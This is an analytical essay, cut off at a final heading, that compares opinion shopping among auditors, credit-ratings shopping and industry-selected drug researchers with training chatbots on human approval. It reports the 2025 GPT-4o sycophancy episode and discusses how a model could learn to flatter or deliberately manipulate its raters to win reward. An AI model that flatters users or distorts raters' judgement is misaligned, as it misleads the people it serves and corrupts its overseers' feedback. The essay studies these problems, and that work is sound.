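# Does capturing an overseer require intent? Auditor shopping as a model of training on human approval

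## What does capturing an overseer mean, and whose intent is in question?

Capture is a term from the study of regulation. An overseer is captured when its judgements come to serve the party it oversees instead of the people it works for. The overseer can be anyone or anything whose job is to correct another party, such as a government agency, an auditor, a person who rates an AI system's answers or an automated grader. People usually associate capture with bribes, or with officials who hope to get a job in the industry. Overseers can also become lenient without a bribe or deal, and scholars disagree about whether that is capture. Their disagreement is about intent, specifically whether somebody has to want the overseer's judgement distorted and, if so, who.

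### A company changes auditors, a chatbot learns to flatter

Publicly traded companies publish accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm examines them. The auditor checks samples of transactions, tests management's estimates and signs an audit opinion, a short statement on whether the accounts give a fair picture under the accounting rules. If the auditor substantially doubts that the company can stay in business in the near future, it has to say so in its report. Accountants call this a going-concern opinion, and lenders and investors treat it as a warning. The company pays for the audit, and its board or a board committee usually picks the auditor.

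Suppose a company has falling sales and a large loan due next spring. Its auditor tells the board to expect a going-concern opinion. The board replaces the auditor with a firm whose partners think the bank will probably renew the loan. They sign an opinion without a going-concern warning, and they believe what they sign. A going-concern opinion rests on a forecast, and two honest accountants can forecast differently. Still, investors now read a milder opinion than they would have because of the company's choice of auditor. Opinion shopping means choosing, keeping or dismissing an auditor according to how favourable its opinion is likely to be.

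Developers of a chatbot start with a language model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses, according to its own description, which Willison (2025) quotes in *2nd May 2025*. The next stage is training on human feedback, in which the model produces outputs and raters (hired workers, or users who click a thumb up or down) judge them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements so that it can score far more outputs than people could read. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more likely by adjusting the policy, which is the chatbot seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The cycle repeats many times.

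A version of this went wrong in public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in side-by-side trials liked it.

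In both auditor shopping and training on human approval, an overseer passes judgement, and a selection process keeps whatever earned a favourable judgement and drops the rest. The outcome drifts towards what suits the party under oversight, without any bribery. The difference is that the company replaces its overseer and stays as it was, while training changes the chatbot and can leave the raters unchanged.

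### A definition that requires intent, and one that does not

The strictest well-known definition of capture is in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which counts regulation as captured when it repeatedly serves the regulated industry rather than the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that critics could in principle refute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

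Carpenter and Moss argue that an industry can profit from a regulation without having arranged it. The gain can come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistakes, or from a rule that serves the public and happens to serve the industry too. They were reacting against a habit in their own field, where the economist George Stigler had held that scholars should deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects, and so presume that whoever gained had arranged to gain. Carpenter and Moss concede that intent is hard to prove and that requiring proof will miss some real cases of capture. They accept this because they think over-diagnosis is far more common, and because a loose charge of capture so often comes with a demand to abolish the agency.

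The definition may be too strict to be of much use. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls it exceptionally demanding and points out that the book's editors offer no uncontroversial example. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry into the American airline business, comes closest, but even there they find capture hard to prove. Yet Wallach also gives a reason to keep the definition strict. In his view, talk of capture lets people pass off accusations of bad faith as neutral science. If scholars drop intent from the definition, the word will probably still sound like an accusation.

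The same volume contains a rival notion, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators lean towards people they count as their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Kwak calls this cultural because it works through shared and mostly unspoken understandings. In an earlier blog post, he described it as the outcomes of capture without any actual corruption. He tells of a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff of the new American consumer-protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," though he worked for the bank's regular regulator.

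The evidence for the idea is indirect. Kwak draws on laboratory studies in which people favour members of their own group even when the experimenter has formed the groups at random, and on counts such as the 148 former employees of financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Neither shows that a given ruling would otherwise have been different. Kwak concedes that proof will be impossible in most cases, and in his blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (Kwak, 2013) he says the hardest part of the work is telling cultural capture from plain ideology. His chapter opens with an example. While a customer was suing Citibank over late fees on credit cards, the regulator of national banks proposed a rule that favoured the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to it. That could be capture, but Kwak grants that it could also be a sincere reading of the statute.

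Carpenter and Moss allow that an agency may be unaware of how far an industry has captured it, but they require intent on the industry's side. A shared outlook therefore counts as capture only if firms set out to create it for their own benefit. Kwak accepts that cultural capture is "not necessarily capture" in that strict sense, but still thinks it worth guarding against.

His regulators come to see things the industry's way. This is accommodation, in which an overseer changes its own judgement, knowingly or not, to suit the party it oversees. The lenient auditor, by contrast, already held its views before the company called. The opinion that investors read changed through selection, in which some variants stay and others go, but none of them changes. Selection can make a body of overseers lean to one side even if no member has been corrupted.

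### Three places to look for intent

People who deny that there was a conspiracy deny only that the overseer and the party under oversight made an agreement. Intent can still lie with either of them alone, or in the selection process.

An overseer can become lenient without being asked. For example, an auditor may soften an opinion to keep a client who hasn't requested it. Kwak describes the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks before the 2008 crisis, as seemingly courting fee-paying "customers" with a promise of lax regulation. The agency could do this without any bank agreeing to anything in advance.

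The party under oversight can also act alone. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that choose their legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. This is opinion shopping in another industry, and it can fully meet their definition because the bank acts knowingly, even though the regulator it picks may be sincere. So the strict definition covers a company that dismisses its auditor to get a milder opinion. It excludes a company that changes auditors to save on fees and happens to get a lenient one, although investors in both companies read the same opinion.

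The intent in question could also be the intent behind the selection process. In auditing, the company does most of the selecting, so its intent is hard to separate from the intent behind the process. In AI training, the two are distinct. An update rule has no intent, but people chose the raters, wrote their instructions and decided what to reward. Those people may have wanted a flattering product, or a useful one, or may not have thought about flattery at all. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, concentrate on cases where a system learns to manipulate though its designers didn't intend it, for instance because manipulation makes approval or watch time easier to win. They insist that designers remain responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could impute an AI system's intention from its designers, the purpose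 of the product, the user, or effects that someone should have foreseen, the last of which replaces intent with foreseeability, as in negligence.

A finding of "no conspiracy" therefore leaves several explanations possible. The auditor may have been lenient without being asked, the company may have shopped for a lenient auditor, or a third party may have set up a process that favours leniency. Perhaps nobody intended the leniency.

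### A test for intent

To tell which of these happened, we need a test for intent that does not depend on confessions. Philosophers and computer scientists have based one on counterfactuals. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would stop if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will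 destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

In symbols, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π′,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y held at the values it takes under π],

and no smaller set than Y meets the condition. (The full definition also keeps track of the circumstances in which each outcome is intended.)

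The clause about smaller sets matters for auditors because a company can nearly always name a second reason for switching. Suppose the new firm's lower fee is worth 3 to management, a clean opinion is worth 4, and the trouble of switching subtracts 2, so switching is worth 5. If the old auditor had promised only a clean opinion, staying would have been worth 4. If it had matched only the fee, staying would have been worth 3. Management would have left in either case, so under a naive test applied to one outcome at a time, it intended neither. If the old auditor had offered both, staying would have been worth 7 and management would have stayed, so the pair passes the test and management intended both outcomes.

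The answer also depends on which alternatives one compares, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a man choosing between jobs. If we compare the lenient firm with a strict firm that charges the same low fee, only the opinion can explain the choice. This comparison is probably more informative when opinion shopping is suspected.

Nobody can read a language model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the behaviour changes. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack. It told the user to call an ambulance and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, and they conclude that it had intended to get the user emergency help. But the test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French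 instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him, but the extra sentence probably just made the request look worse. A change in behaviour is evidence of intent only if the intervention changed nothing else that the model responds to.

### Habit, reward-seeking and manipulation

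*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, treats reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever internal patterns led to rewarded behaviour. Quite different patterns can earn the same reward, so a chatbot that pleases its raters may be doing any of three things, and we can't tell which from its reward.

The simplest case is a habit that happens to please. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of sycophantic remarks to the user. The habit exists because approval strengthened it in training, but the model does not flatter in order to win approval. It would still flatter if approval were guaranteed either way. Ward and colleagues discuss a game-playing agent with this structure. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of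 the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the right. By the test for intent, the agent had never intended to get the coin, even though getting it had earned the agent reward. A habit of this kind would be enough to produce the GPT-4o episode.

Reward-seeking is reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that reasoning. If approval were guaranteed, a reward-seeker would lose its motive, and its behaviour should change. A reward-seeker may please the grader honestly. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender system earns 1 if its user watches and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything that matches his taste, comedy or drama, and also anything addictive. The system can get full marks either by learning what he likes and showing him that, or by showing him addictive content every time. Its aim is to make him watch in both cases, but only the second policy exploits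 him. Likewise, a chatbot that seeks a rater's approval can get it by being right, if the rater can recognise a right answer.

Deliberate manipulation requires a further intention. The system must choose an output because it will give the rater a false belief or otherwise distort the rater's judgement. The false belief is then a means to approval, and by the counterfactual test an agent intends its means as well as its end. Some cases fall between this and honest pleasing. A reward-seeking model may adopt a confident tone because raters score confidence highly, and some raters may then believe things that are untrue. If the model would have chosen that tone whether or not anyone was misled, the false beliefs are unintended, as in the case of Alice's car. This may still count as manipulation on some views. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron, who holds that a person manipulates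 if he pursues an aim and is reckless about the means, even if he never intended to manipulate anyone.

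## Do companies get lenient auditors by switching?

Most companies that change auditors after a going-concern opinion get another one from the new auditor. Chow and Rice (1982) and Krishnan (1994) found that opinions do not generally improve after a switch, so either companies were not shopping for opinions or the shopping did not work. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 30,333 US company-years (one company in one year) between 2004 and 2012. Among companies with a going-concern opinion the year before, 82% of those that switched auditors received another, against 84% of those that stayed.

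Later studies have found successful opinion shopping in Britain, the United States, China and Spain, even though these figures make switching look almost useless. The findings differ largely because the later studies used a different comparison.

### The opinion the company did not get

Lennox argued in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000) that last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would have written this year. Suppose a company received a going-concern opinion last year and its business has since got worse. Its old auditor would almost certainly issue another. A new auditor would probably do so too, but the chance is lower. If the company switches and still gets a going-concern opinion, the record shows two in a row, even though switching made the second less likely. The early studies also left out companies that kept their auditors, but a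 company can shop by staying if it expects its present auditor to be more lenient than a new one.

Lennox therefore estimates what would have happened had each company decided otherwise. He first fits a statistical model that predicts the chance of an unfavourable opinion from the company's finances, its opinion the year before and whether it has just dismissed its auditor. From this model he calculates two chances for every company, one if it switches and one if it stays. Only one of these choices actually happens, so he has to infer the other chance from similar companies that made the other choice. The difference shows whether the company has anything to gain:

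S = P(unfavourable opinion | switch) − P(unfavourable opinion | stay)

A negative S means that switching lowers the company's risk. Lennox then tests whether companies with a lower S dismiss their auditors more often.

Two years later, in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), Lennox applied the method to American companies. He subtracts in the opposite order, so his signs are the reverse of those used here, but his published coefficients are enough to work an example. Take a company that ranks exactly in the middle for profitability, size, debt and the other financial measures, has not defaulted on its bonds, and received an unfavourable opinion last year. If it keeps its auditor, its score in the model is −0.495, which the normal curve converts to a 31% chance of another unfavourable opinion. Dismissing the auditor adds 0.17 to any company's score and, if last year's opinion was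 unfavourable, also subtracts 0.85. This company's new score is therefore −1.175, which converts to a 12% chance, so S is 12 − 31, or −19 percentage points.

Weaker companies can gain more by switching. If the same company were at the 25th percentile for profitability and size, its risk would be 66% with its old auditor and 39% with a new one. A mid-ranking company with a clean opinion last year has no reason to switch, since its risk is about 0.5% with its old auditor and 0.8% with a new one.

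Lennox looked at the United States because its strict disclosure rules might have explained why American studies had found no shopping. American companies must promptly announce a change of auditor and report any recent disagreement or unfavourable opinion, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. His data covered 1996 to 1998 and contained 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which the company kept its auditor. About nine in ten of the unfavourable opinions were going-concern opinions.

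He found that American companies also dismissed their auditors more often when switching lowered their risk of an unfavourable opinion, and he estimates that opinion shopping motivated 142 of the dismissals, or 17%. Switching lowered the predicted risk by 18 percentage points on average in these cases, while it raised the risk by nearly 2 points in the other dismissals. The earlier studies had averaged over both groups, which in his view is why they found no improvement.

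### What the 17% counts

The 17% estimate is cruder than the method behind it. In Lennox's prediction equation, a dismissal changes a company's score only through the two numbers in the example, 0.17 and −0.85, so the sign of S depends only on last year's opinion. Every dismissal after an unfavourable opinion therefore counts as shopping, and no dismissal after a clean one does.

This misclassifies some companies. It counts a company as a shopper if it received a going-concern opinion and then switched auditors because of a dispute over fees. It also misses a clear case of opinion shopping, in which a company that got a clean opinion last year is warned privately by its auditor that a going-concern opinion is coming and dismisses the auditor before receiving it.

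Some dismissals would also follow an unfavourable opinion by coincidence. About 6.9% of the opinions in the sample were unfavourable. If the rate was similar a year earlier, and companies dismissed auditors without regard to their opinions, roughly 57 of the 828 dismissals would have followed an unfavourable one. The excess is about 85, or one in ten of all dismissals. Small, indebted and unprofitable companies also change auditors more often and receive more bad opinions, so even part of this excess may have nothing to do with shopping. Lennox allows for these differences in his test, and the relation between S and dismissal remains strong. It also holds when he removes the 163 companies that gave a reason for the dismissal, most commonly lower fees.

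A harder problem is that managers know things that don't appear in the accounts. For example, the bank may have privately agreed to renew a company's loan, and management may switch auditors because it is annoyed by last year's gloomy opinion. The new auditor gives a clean opinion, but the old one might have done the same this year. The model can only compare the company with others whose accounts look similar, so its estimate of the effect of switching would include this improvement. I would therefore treat the 17% as a rough upper estimate for shopping after a bad opinion, which excludes companies that switch before they receive one.

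### Late dismissals and unhappy committees

The timing of dismissals is better evidence of motive. The dismissals that Lennox attributes to shopping came a median of 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for the others. He suggests that companies may wait until they are fairly sure what their current auditor will do, may want to leave the new auditor little time to find problems, or may need longer to find a compliant auditor. In each case, management is thinking about the audit opinion when it changes auditors.

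But a company in serious trouble may switch auditors late and still fail to get a clean opinion. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* compares companies that changed auditors while the annual audit was under way with companies that changed earlier. The late switchers were riskier and more likely to receive a going-concern opinion in their first year with the new auditor. They were also more likely to announce a restatement, which is a correction to accounts they had already published.

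Lennox also looked at audit committees, the parts of company boards that oversee the accounts and the auditor. Committees approved 38% of the dismissals he attributes to shopping and 65% of the others. A missing approval might only mean that nobody asked the committee, so he checked how often committees met. After adjusting for company size, he found that committees at suspected shoppers met no less often than others, and he concludes that they were objecting rather than uninvolved. Independent members were more likely to leave committees that disapproved, but company filings don't show whether they resigned in protest or management pushed them out.

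Every company in this comparison had dismissed its auditor. Companies did not have to disclose the audit committee's role when they kept an auditor, so Lennox could not count the cases in which a committee prevented shopping. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, later made audit committees directly responsible for appointing auditors.

### Did most distressed companies shop?

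The highest estimate comes from companies in financial trouble. *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality* (Chung, Sonu and colleagues, 2019) applied Lennox's approach to 11,628 company-years from American companies with a loss or a negative cash flow from operations. According to the American Accounting Association's press release on the study, *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), 57% of the companies were classed as opinion shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

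Chung and her co-authors class a company as a shopper if it made whichever choice the model favoured, including keeping its auditor. Most companies keep their auditor every year out of habit, so many of them will match the pattern without trying. The result therefore doesn't show that more than half of troubled American companies went looking for a lenient auditor.

The number of accidental matches is easy to work out. Let p be the share of companies for which the model favours switching, and s the share that actually switch. If the two are unrelated, the share that match is

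ps + (1 − p)(1 − s).

When p is one half, half of all companies match, however many of them switch. Suppose instead that the model favours switching for 40% of companies and that 8% switch, as in Choi and colleagues' sample. Then 58% match by chance. A figure of 57% could therefore arise even if no company considered its auditor's opinion.

The gap between 16% and 28% also comes partly from how companies are sorted into shoppers and non-shoppers. Going-concern opinions tend to repeat. Suppose the model usually predicts, as Lennox's does, that a company that has just received one has a better chance of a clean opinion if it leaves its auditor. Companies that stay after a going-concern opinion then count as non-shoppers, while companies that stay with a clean record count as shoppers. The non-shoppers would therefore receive more going-concern opinions even if switching had no effect. The sorting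 also explains some of the difference among bankrupt companies, although that comparison still shows that many of the clean opinions were mistaken.

The difference between shoppers that switched auditors and those that stayed is more persuasive. Chung and colleagues find that missed warnings and restatements were more common among shoppers that switched, while shoppers that stayed restated their accounts no more often than non-shoppers. Habit can explain why so many companies match the pattern by staying, but not why the accounts of those that switched turned out worse. Chung and colleagues also find that opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, just after the new American audit regulator began work, and then returned to its earlier level. Some of the measured shopping is probably coincidence in every year, but coincidence alone would not obviously produce a dip at that time.

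### Changing the partner instead of the firm

A company can sometimes get a different auditor without changing audit firms. One partner at the firm leads each audit, and a dissatisfied client can ask for a different one. In China these partners sign the audit report, so researchers can track them individually. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) uses 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 to compare each company's predicted audit opinion with and without a change of partner. It concludes that companies successfully shop for partners within the same firm.

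Shopping worked more often when the client was economically important to the audit firm, and less often when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Chen and her co-authors also looked at the auditors' records, which is unusual in this literature. When the opinion improved after a change of partner, the new partner had been significantly more likely to issue clean opinions than the previous one. In these cases, the client's earnings figures were also less reliable.

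In these cases the audit firm decides whom to assign. A client can press for a change, but the firm can refuse or send somebody just as strict. The firm may give in to please an important client, while the partner it sends is simply an optimist. Chen and colleagues mention an American example. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at its audit firm, Arthur Andersen, questioned some of Enron's practices. Under pressure from Enron's management, the firm removed him from the account, without anyone needing to change his mind or his successor's.

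The Chinese result may not hold elsewhere. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied the same method to a long series of Spanish data and found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners. The Chinese researchers had chosen China partly because its audit firms had weak quality controls, faced little risk of lawsuits and competed fiercely for clients. Competition seems to matter in America too. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that companies successfully shop for clean opinions on their internal controls (the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts), mainly where audit firms compete hard.

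### When a second opinion is a better one

Auditors make mistakes both by giving clean opinions to companies that then go bankrupt and by giving going-concern opinions to companies that survive. The second mistake, a false alarm, can harm a company because lenders may become reluctant to lend to it. Managers who are confident in their business therefore have a decent reason to look for an auditor who understands it better.

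Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, use data from 2000 to 2017 and conclude that American companies avoid going-concern opinions by moving between offices of one audit firm. But successful shopping was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and these companies tended to choose offices with few false alarms. They later reported higher-quality earnings than companies that shopped without success. Smith School of Business' *shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one*, an account of the research from one author's university, adds that companies were more likely to go to larger offices with relevant expertise.

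The innocent explanation is plausible because of the quality of the later earnings figures and because the successful shoppers were mostly sound companies. A low rate of false alarms would not be enough to support it, since an office that never issued a going-concern opinion would have no false alarms and would be useless to investors. The successful shoppers chose an auditor by the opinion they expected, just as the company with the doubtful loan did, but investors probably ended up better informed.

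So a company may deliberately shop for a new auditor without capturing it, if the old auditor was wrong and the new one is right.

### Did the company find a lenient auditor or make one?

Choi and colleagues distinguish switching to an auditor who honestly takes a different view from switching to one who will give way under pressure. They reason that an honest difference of view should affect the audit opinion but should not make the rest of the accounts worse, and that the company would not need to pay extra for it.

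Choi and colleagues identified 1,004 switches in which the model predicted a lower risk of a going-concern opinion with the new auditor, and compared them with 1,520 other switches. The suspected shoppers paid their new auditors roughly 6% more than other switchers did. Their profits contained larger discretionary accruals, which are gains and losses that have not yet turned into cash and are not explained by the normal course of business. After adjustment for other factors, these accruals were about 8.9% of the previous year's assets, compared with 4.0% for the other switchers. The suspected shoppers also restated their accounts more often. Choi and colleagues conclude that the new auditors had lost some of their independence.

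I don't think the evidence fully supports Choi and colleagues' conclusion. New auditors may charge more because a troubled client needs more work. They reply that more work should have produced better accounts, but a management that shops for opinions may also present worse accounts to any auditor. Bad accounts also don't show that the auditor gave way to this particular client, since an auditor who is lenient about going-concern warnings may always have been lenient about accruals too.

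There is still good reason to think that a new auditor is easier to pressure. The American Accounting Association explains that a new auditor spends money getting to know the client and must keep the client for some time to earn it back. Losing the client early might also damage the auditor's reputation. An auditor who has been there for years has recovered some or all of those costs and has less to lose from a disagreement. The company has paid to search for a new auditor, which suggests that it cares a good deal about the result. All this is consistent with the finding that restatements rose only among the shoppers that switched auditors.

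Some evidence suggests that companies also find auditors who were already lenient. The Chinese partners had a record of giving clean opinions. In the American study of distressed companies, the audit firms that more often took on companies switching auditors to shop for an opinion also did poorer audits for their other clients, and they tended to be outside the four largest firms. Pressure from one new client is unlikely to explain poor audits of all the others.

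DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, add a third possibility, that the new auditor is fooled. They studied changes in accounting estimates, such as the number of years a company expects to use a machine. A longer estimate spreads the machine's cost over more years, which raises this year's profit. Companies have to report such changes in a footnote, with the exact effect on profit, so they are easier to measure than accruals.

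DeFond and colleagues followed American companies for the three years before and after 1,809 changes of auditor. Before the switch, managers chose to change an accounting estimate in a way that raised profit in 2.0% of company-years. After the switch, the likelihood rose by about 2.5 percentage points, more than doubling. Changes that lowered profit, or that outside events such as a court settlement had forced on the company, did not become more common, which makes a general upheaval in the business a less likely explanation. Companies that raised profits in this way after switching were more likely to restate their earnings downwards later, and their shares did worse.

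The study supports the idea that companies search for lenient auditors. They tended to move to auditors whose other clients were more likely to report changes of estimate that raised profit. But DeFond and colleagues say they can't tell whether a given new auditor knowingly allowed a doubtful change or let it through because it lacked experience with the client. A new auditor knows less about the business than the old one did, and management can take advantage of that. An auditor misled in this way gives an honest opinion based on a false belief that came from management.

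Studies of switching also miss auditors who keep a client by giving in before it leaves. Choi and colleagues cite Dye (1991) for the point that the threat of dismissal alone may influence an auditor who fears losing the fee. If the threat works, the company has no reason to leave, and the case looks like an ordinary renewal. A theoretical paper by Lu (2006) concludes instead that neither the threat nor the switch impairs independence, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence on accounts after a switch. How much leniency companies obtain by threatening to leave is unknown.

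### Whose intent the data can show

The case for intent is strongest on the company's side. Companies leave their auditors late in the year, sometimes against the wishes of their own audit committees, and move towards auditors who are more lenient with their other clients. Accidental drift could explain some of this, but I find it hard to believe it explains all of it. None of these studies could run the counterfactual test, since researchers cannot guarantee a company a mild opinion from its old auditor.

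We can infer much less about the auditors. Some probably do knowingly give way to clients, and the higher fees are at least suggestive of this. But opinions would also improve if every auditor were sincere and companies moved to the more optimistic ones. They would improve even if no auditor were consistently lenient, provided that the auditors' honest errors differed and companies could predict whose error would favour them.

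## Can selection alone bias a body of honest overseers?

A company that can choose among honest auditors can get a milder opinion than it deserves, even if no auditor is too lenient on average. We can calculate how much milder with simple arithmetic.

### The most lenient of several honest auditors

In a simple model, each auditor's estimate of a company's financial strength is the true strength plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within s of the truth. If the company picks an auditor at random, the estimate will be right on average. But if it picks the auditor who gives the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by an average of 0.56s with two auditors to choose from, 1.16s with five, and 1.54s with ten.

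*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these figures from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Smith and Winkler describe a manager who estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen project is worth less than its estimate, even though no single estimate was biased, because the manager is more likely to choose a project if they have overestimated it.

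The proof for auditors doesn't assume that their estimates follow a normal curve. The highest of five estimates is always at least as high as the first auditor's. The first auditor is right on average, so the highest estimate can't be too low on average. It will be too high on average if any of the other four auditors sometimes gives a higher figure than the first.

Audit opinions are yes-or-no judgements, so a company needs only an auditor who puts it above the line for a clean opinion. If its true strength is half a standard deviation below that line, a single auditor will pass it only if his error exceeds 0.5s in its favour, which happens about 31% of the time. The chance that five auditors would all refuse is 0.69⁵, or 16%, so the company can find a clean opinion among five honest auditors about 84% of the time. A company two standard deviations below the line has a 2% chance with one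 auditor and still only 11% with five, so shopping among honest auditors mostly helps borderline cases.

The 84% is too high for real companies. Auditors learn the same standards and examine the same accounts, so they share some of their errors, and a company can't gain from a shared error by choosing among them. If the correlation between any two auditors' errors is ρ, the average bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of one half, the most lenient of five auditors overrates the company by 0.82s on average, instead of 1.16s.

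A company also has to choose its auditor before it sees the opinions. If its guesses about who will be lenient correlate at r with the auditors' actual errors, the bias is r times as large. A correlation of one half would cut it from 1.16s to 0.58s, and a correlation of zero would eliminate it.

Each auditor is unbiased across all the companies that might hire him, but too lenient on average with those that do hire him, because they tend to choose him when his error favours them. An auditor who kept track of his forecasts could notice this and become stricter, but he would then lose some of those clients to colleagues who had not noticed.

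Auditor shopping is the worst case of the optimizer's curse because all the estimates are of the same company, so a higher one can only reflect a more favourable error. When the options differ in value, the highest estimate often belongs to the best option. For three projects of equal value, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their simulation.

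### Rating agencies and complicated assets

*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models the market for credit ratings on the same principle. A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. In the model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but a bank auctioning a bundle of loans can first collect ratings from several agencies and show investors only the best.

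Investors pay more when they are less uncertain, so the bank has a reason to show them all the ratings. For a simple asset, the agencies nearly agree, so the bank would gain almost nothing by hiding the lower ratings, and it discloses them all. As assets become more complex, the ratings spread out. Past a certain level of complexity, the bank does better by showing only the highest rating, and published ratings become inflated even though no agency has changed its standards.

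Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the ratings failures before the 2008 financial crisis, in a summary published by CEPR, a network of economists. Issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Issuers may have been able to shop for ratings all along but had little to gain from it until assets became complicated. An issuer who shops may then prefer an even more complicated asset, because it offers a wider range of ratings.

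Skreta and Veldkamp point out that complex bundles of debt defaulted more often than simple corporate bonds with the same rating. This fits their model, but shopping isn't the only possible explanation. Agencies may all have made the same mistake, such as underestimating how many mortgages would default together. They may also have inflated ratings to please the issuers who paid them, which is easier when the rules leave room for judgement. Skreta and Veldkamp think all three probably contributed.

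In their model, shopping can raise prices only while investors are unaware of it. An investor who knew that a bank had shown the highest of five independent ratings could subtract 1.16s and be right on average. The corrected figure would be more accurate than a single agency's rating, with a typical error of 0.67s instead of s. But the investor would need to know how many ratings the bank had collected.

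### Heart drugs and the scientists who tested them

In these examples, a customer chooses among overseers without changing the profession, but selection can also change what a whole profession believes. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that this happened to American cardiology in the 1980s. Scientists who test drugs oversee the companies that make them, since doctors and regulators rely on the tests to learn whether a drug works.

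An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, precedes most heart attacks, so cardiologists thought that drugs that suppressed arrhythmias might prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed the idea in 1979, but warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether they survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias. This takes days or weeks to measure, whereas a survival study takes years and costs far more.

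Drug companies worked with Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference they organised on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs. Speakers there argued that measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive. Researchers with other views attended but did not give the talks on how to measure whether a drug worked. The companies paid for more studies of arrhythmia suppression, and the method gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. Researchers who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the FDA's advisory panels.

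In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with the companies. Holman and Bruner conclude that industry did not need to corrupt anybody, because it found scientists who already held convenient views and made them more productive. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that these scientists need not have used bad methods, since they may have chosen to study different questions.

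But a scientist who keeps the same opinion for ten years may do so partly because of his funding. After Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Any scientist who knew about this had a reason not to do the same. The history can't rule out that funding influenced scientists' opinions, even unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner turned to a simulation in which funding cannot affect what a scientist believes.

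### Twenty simulated scientists

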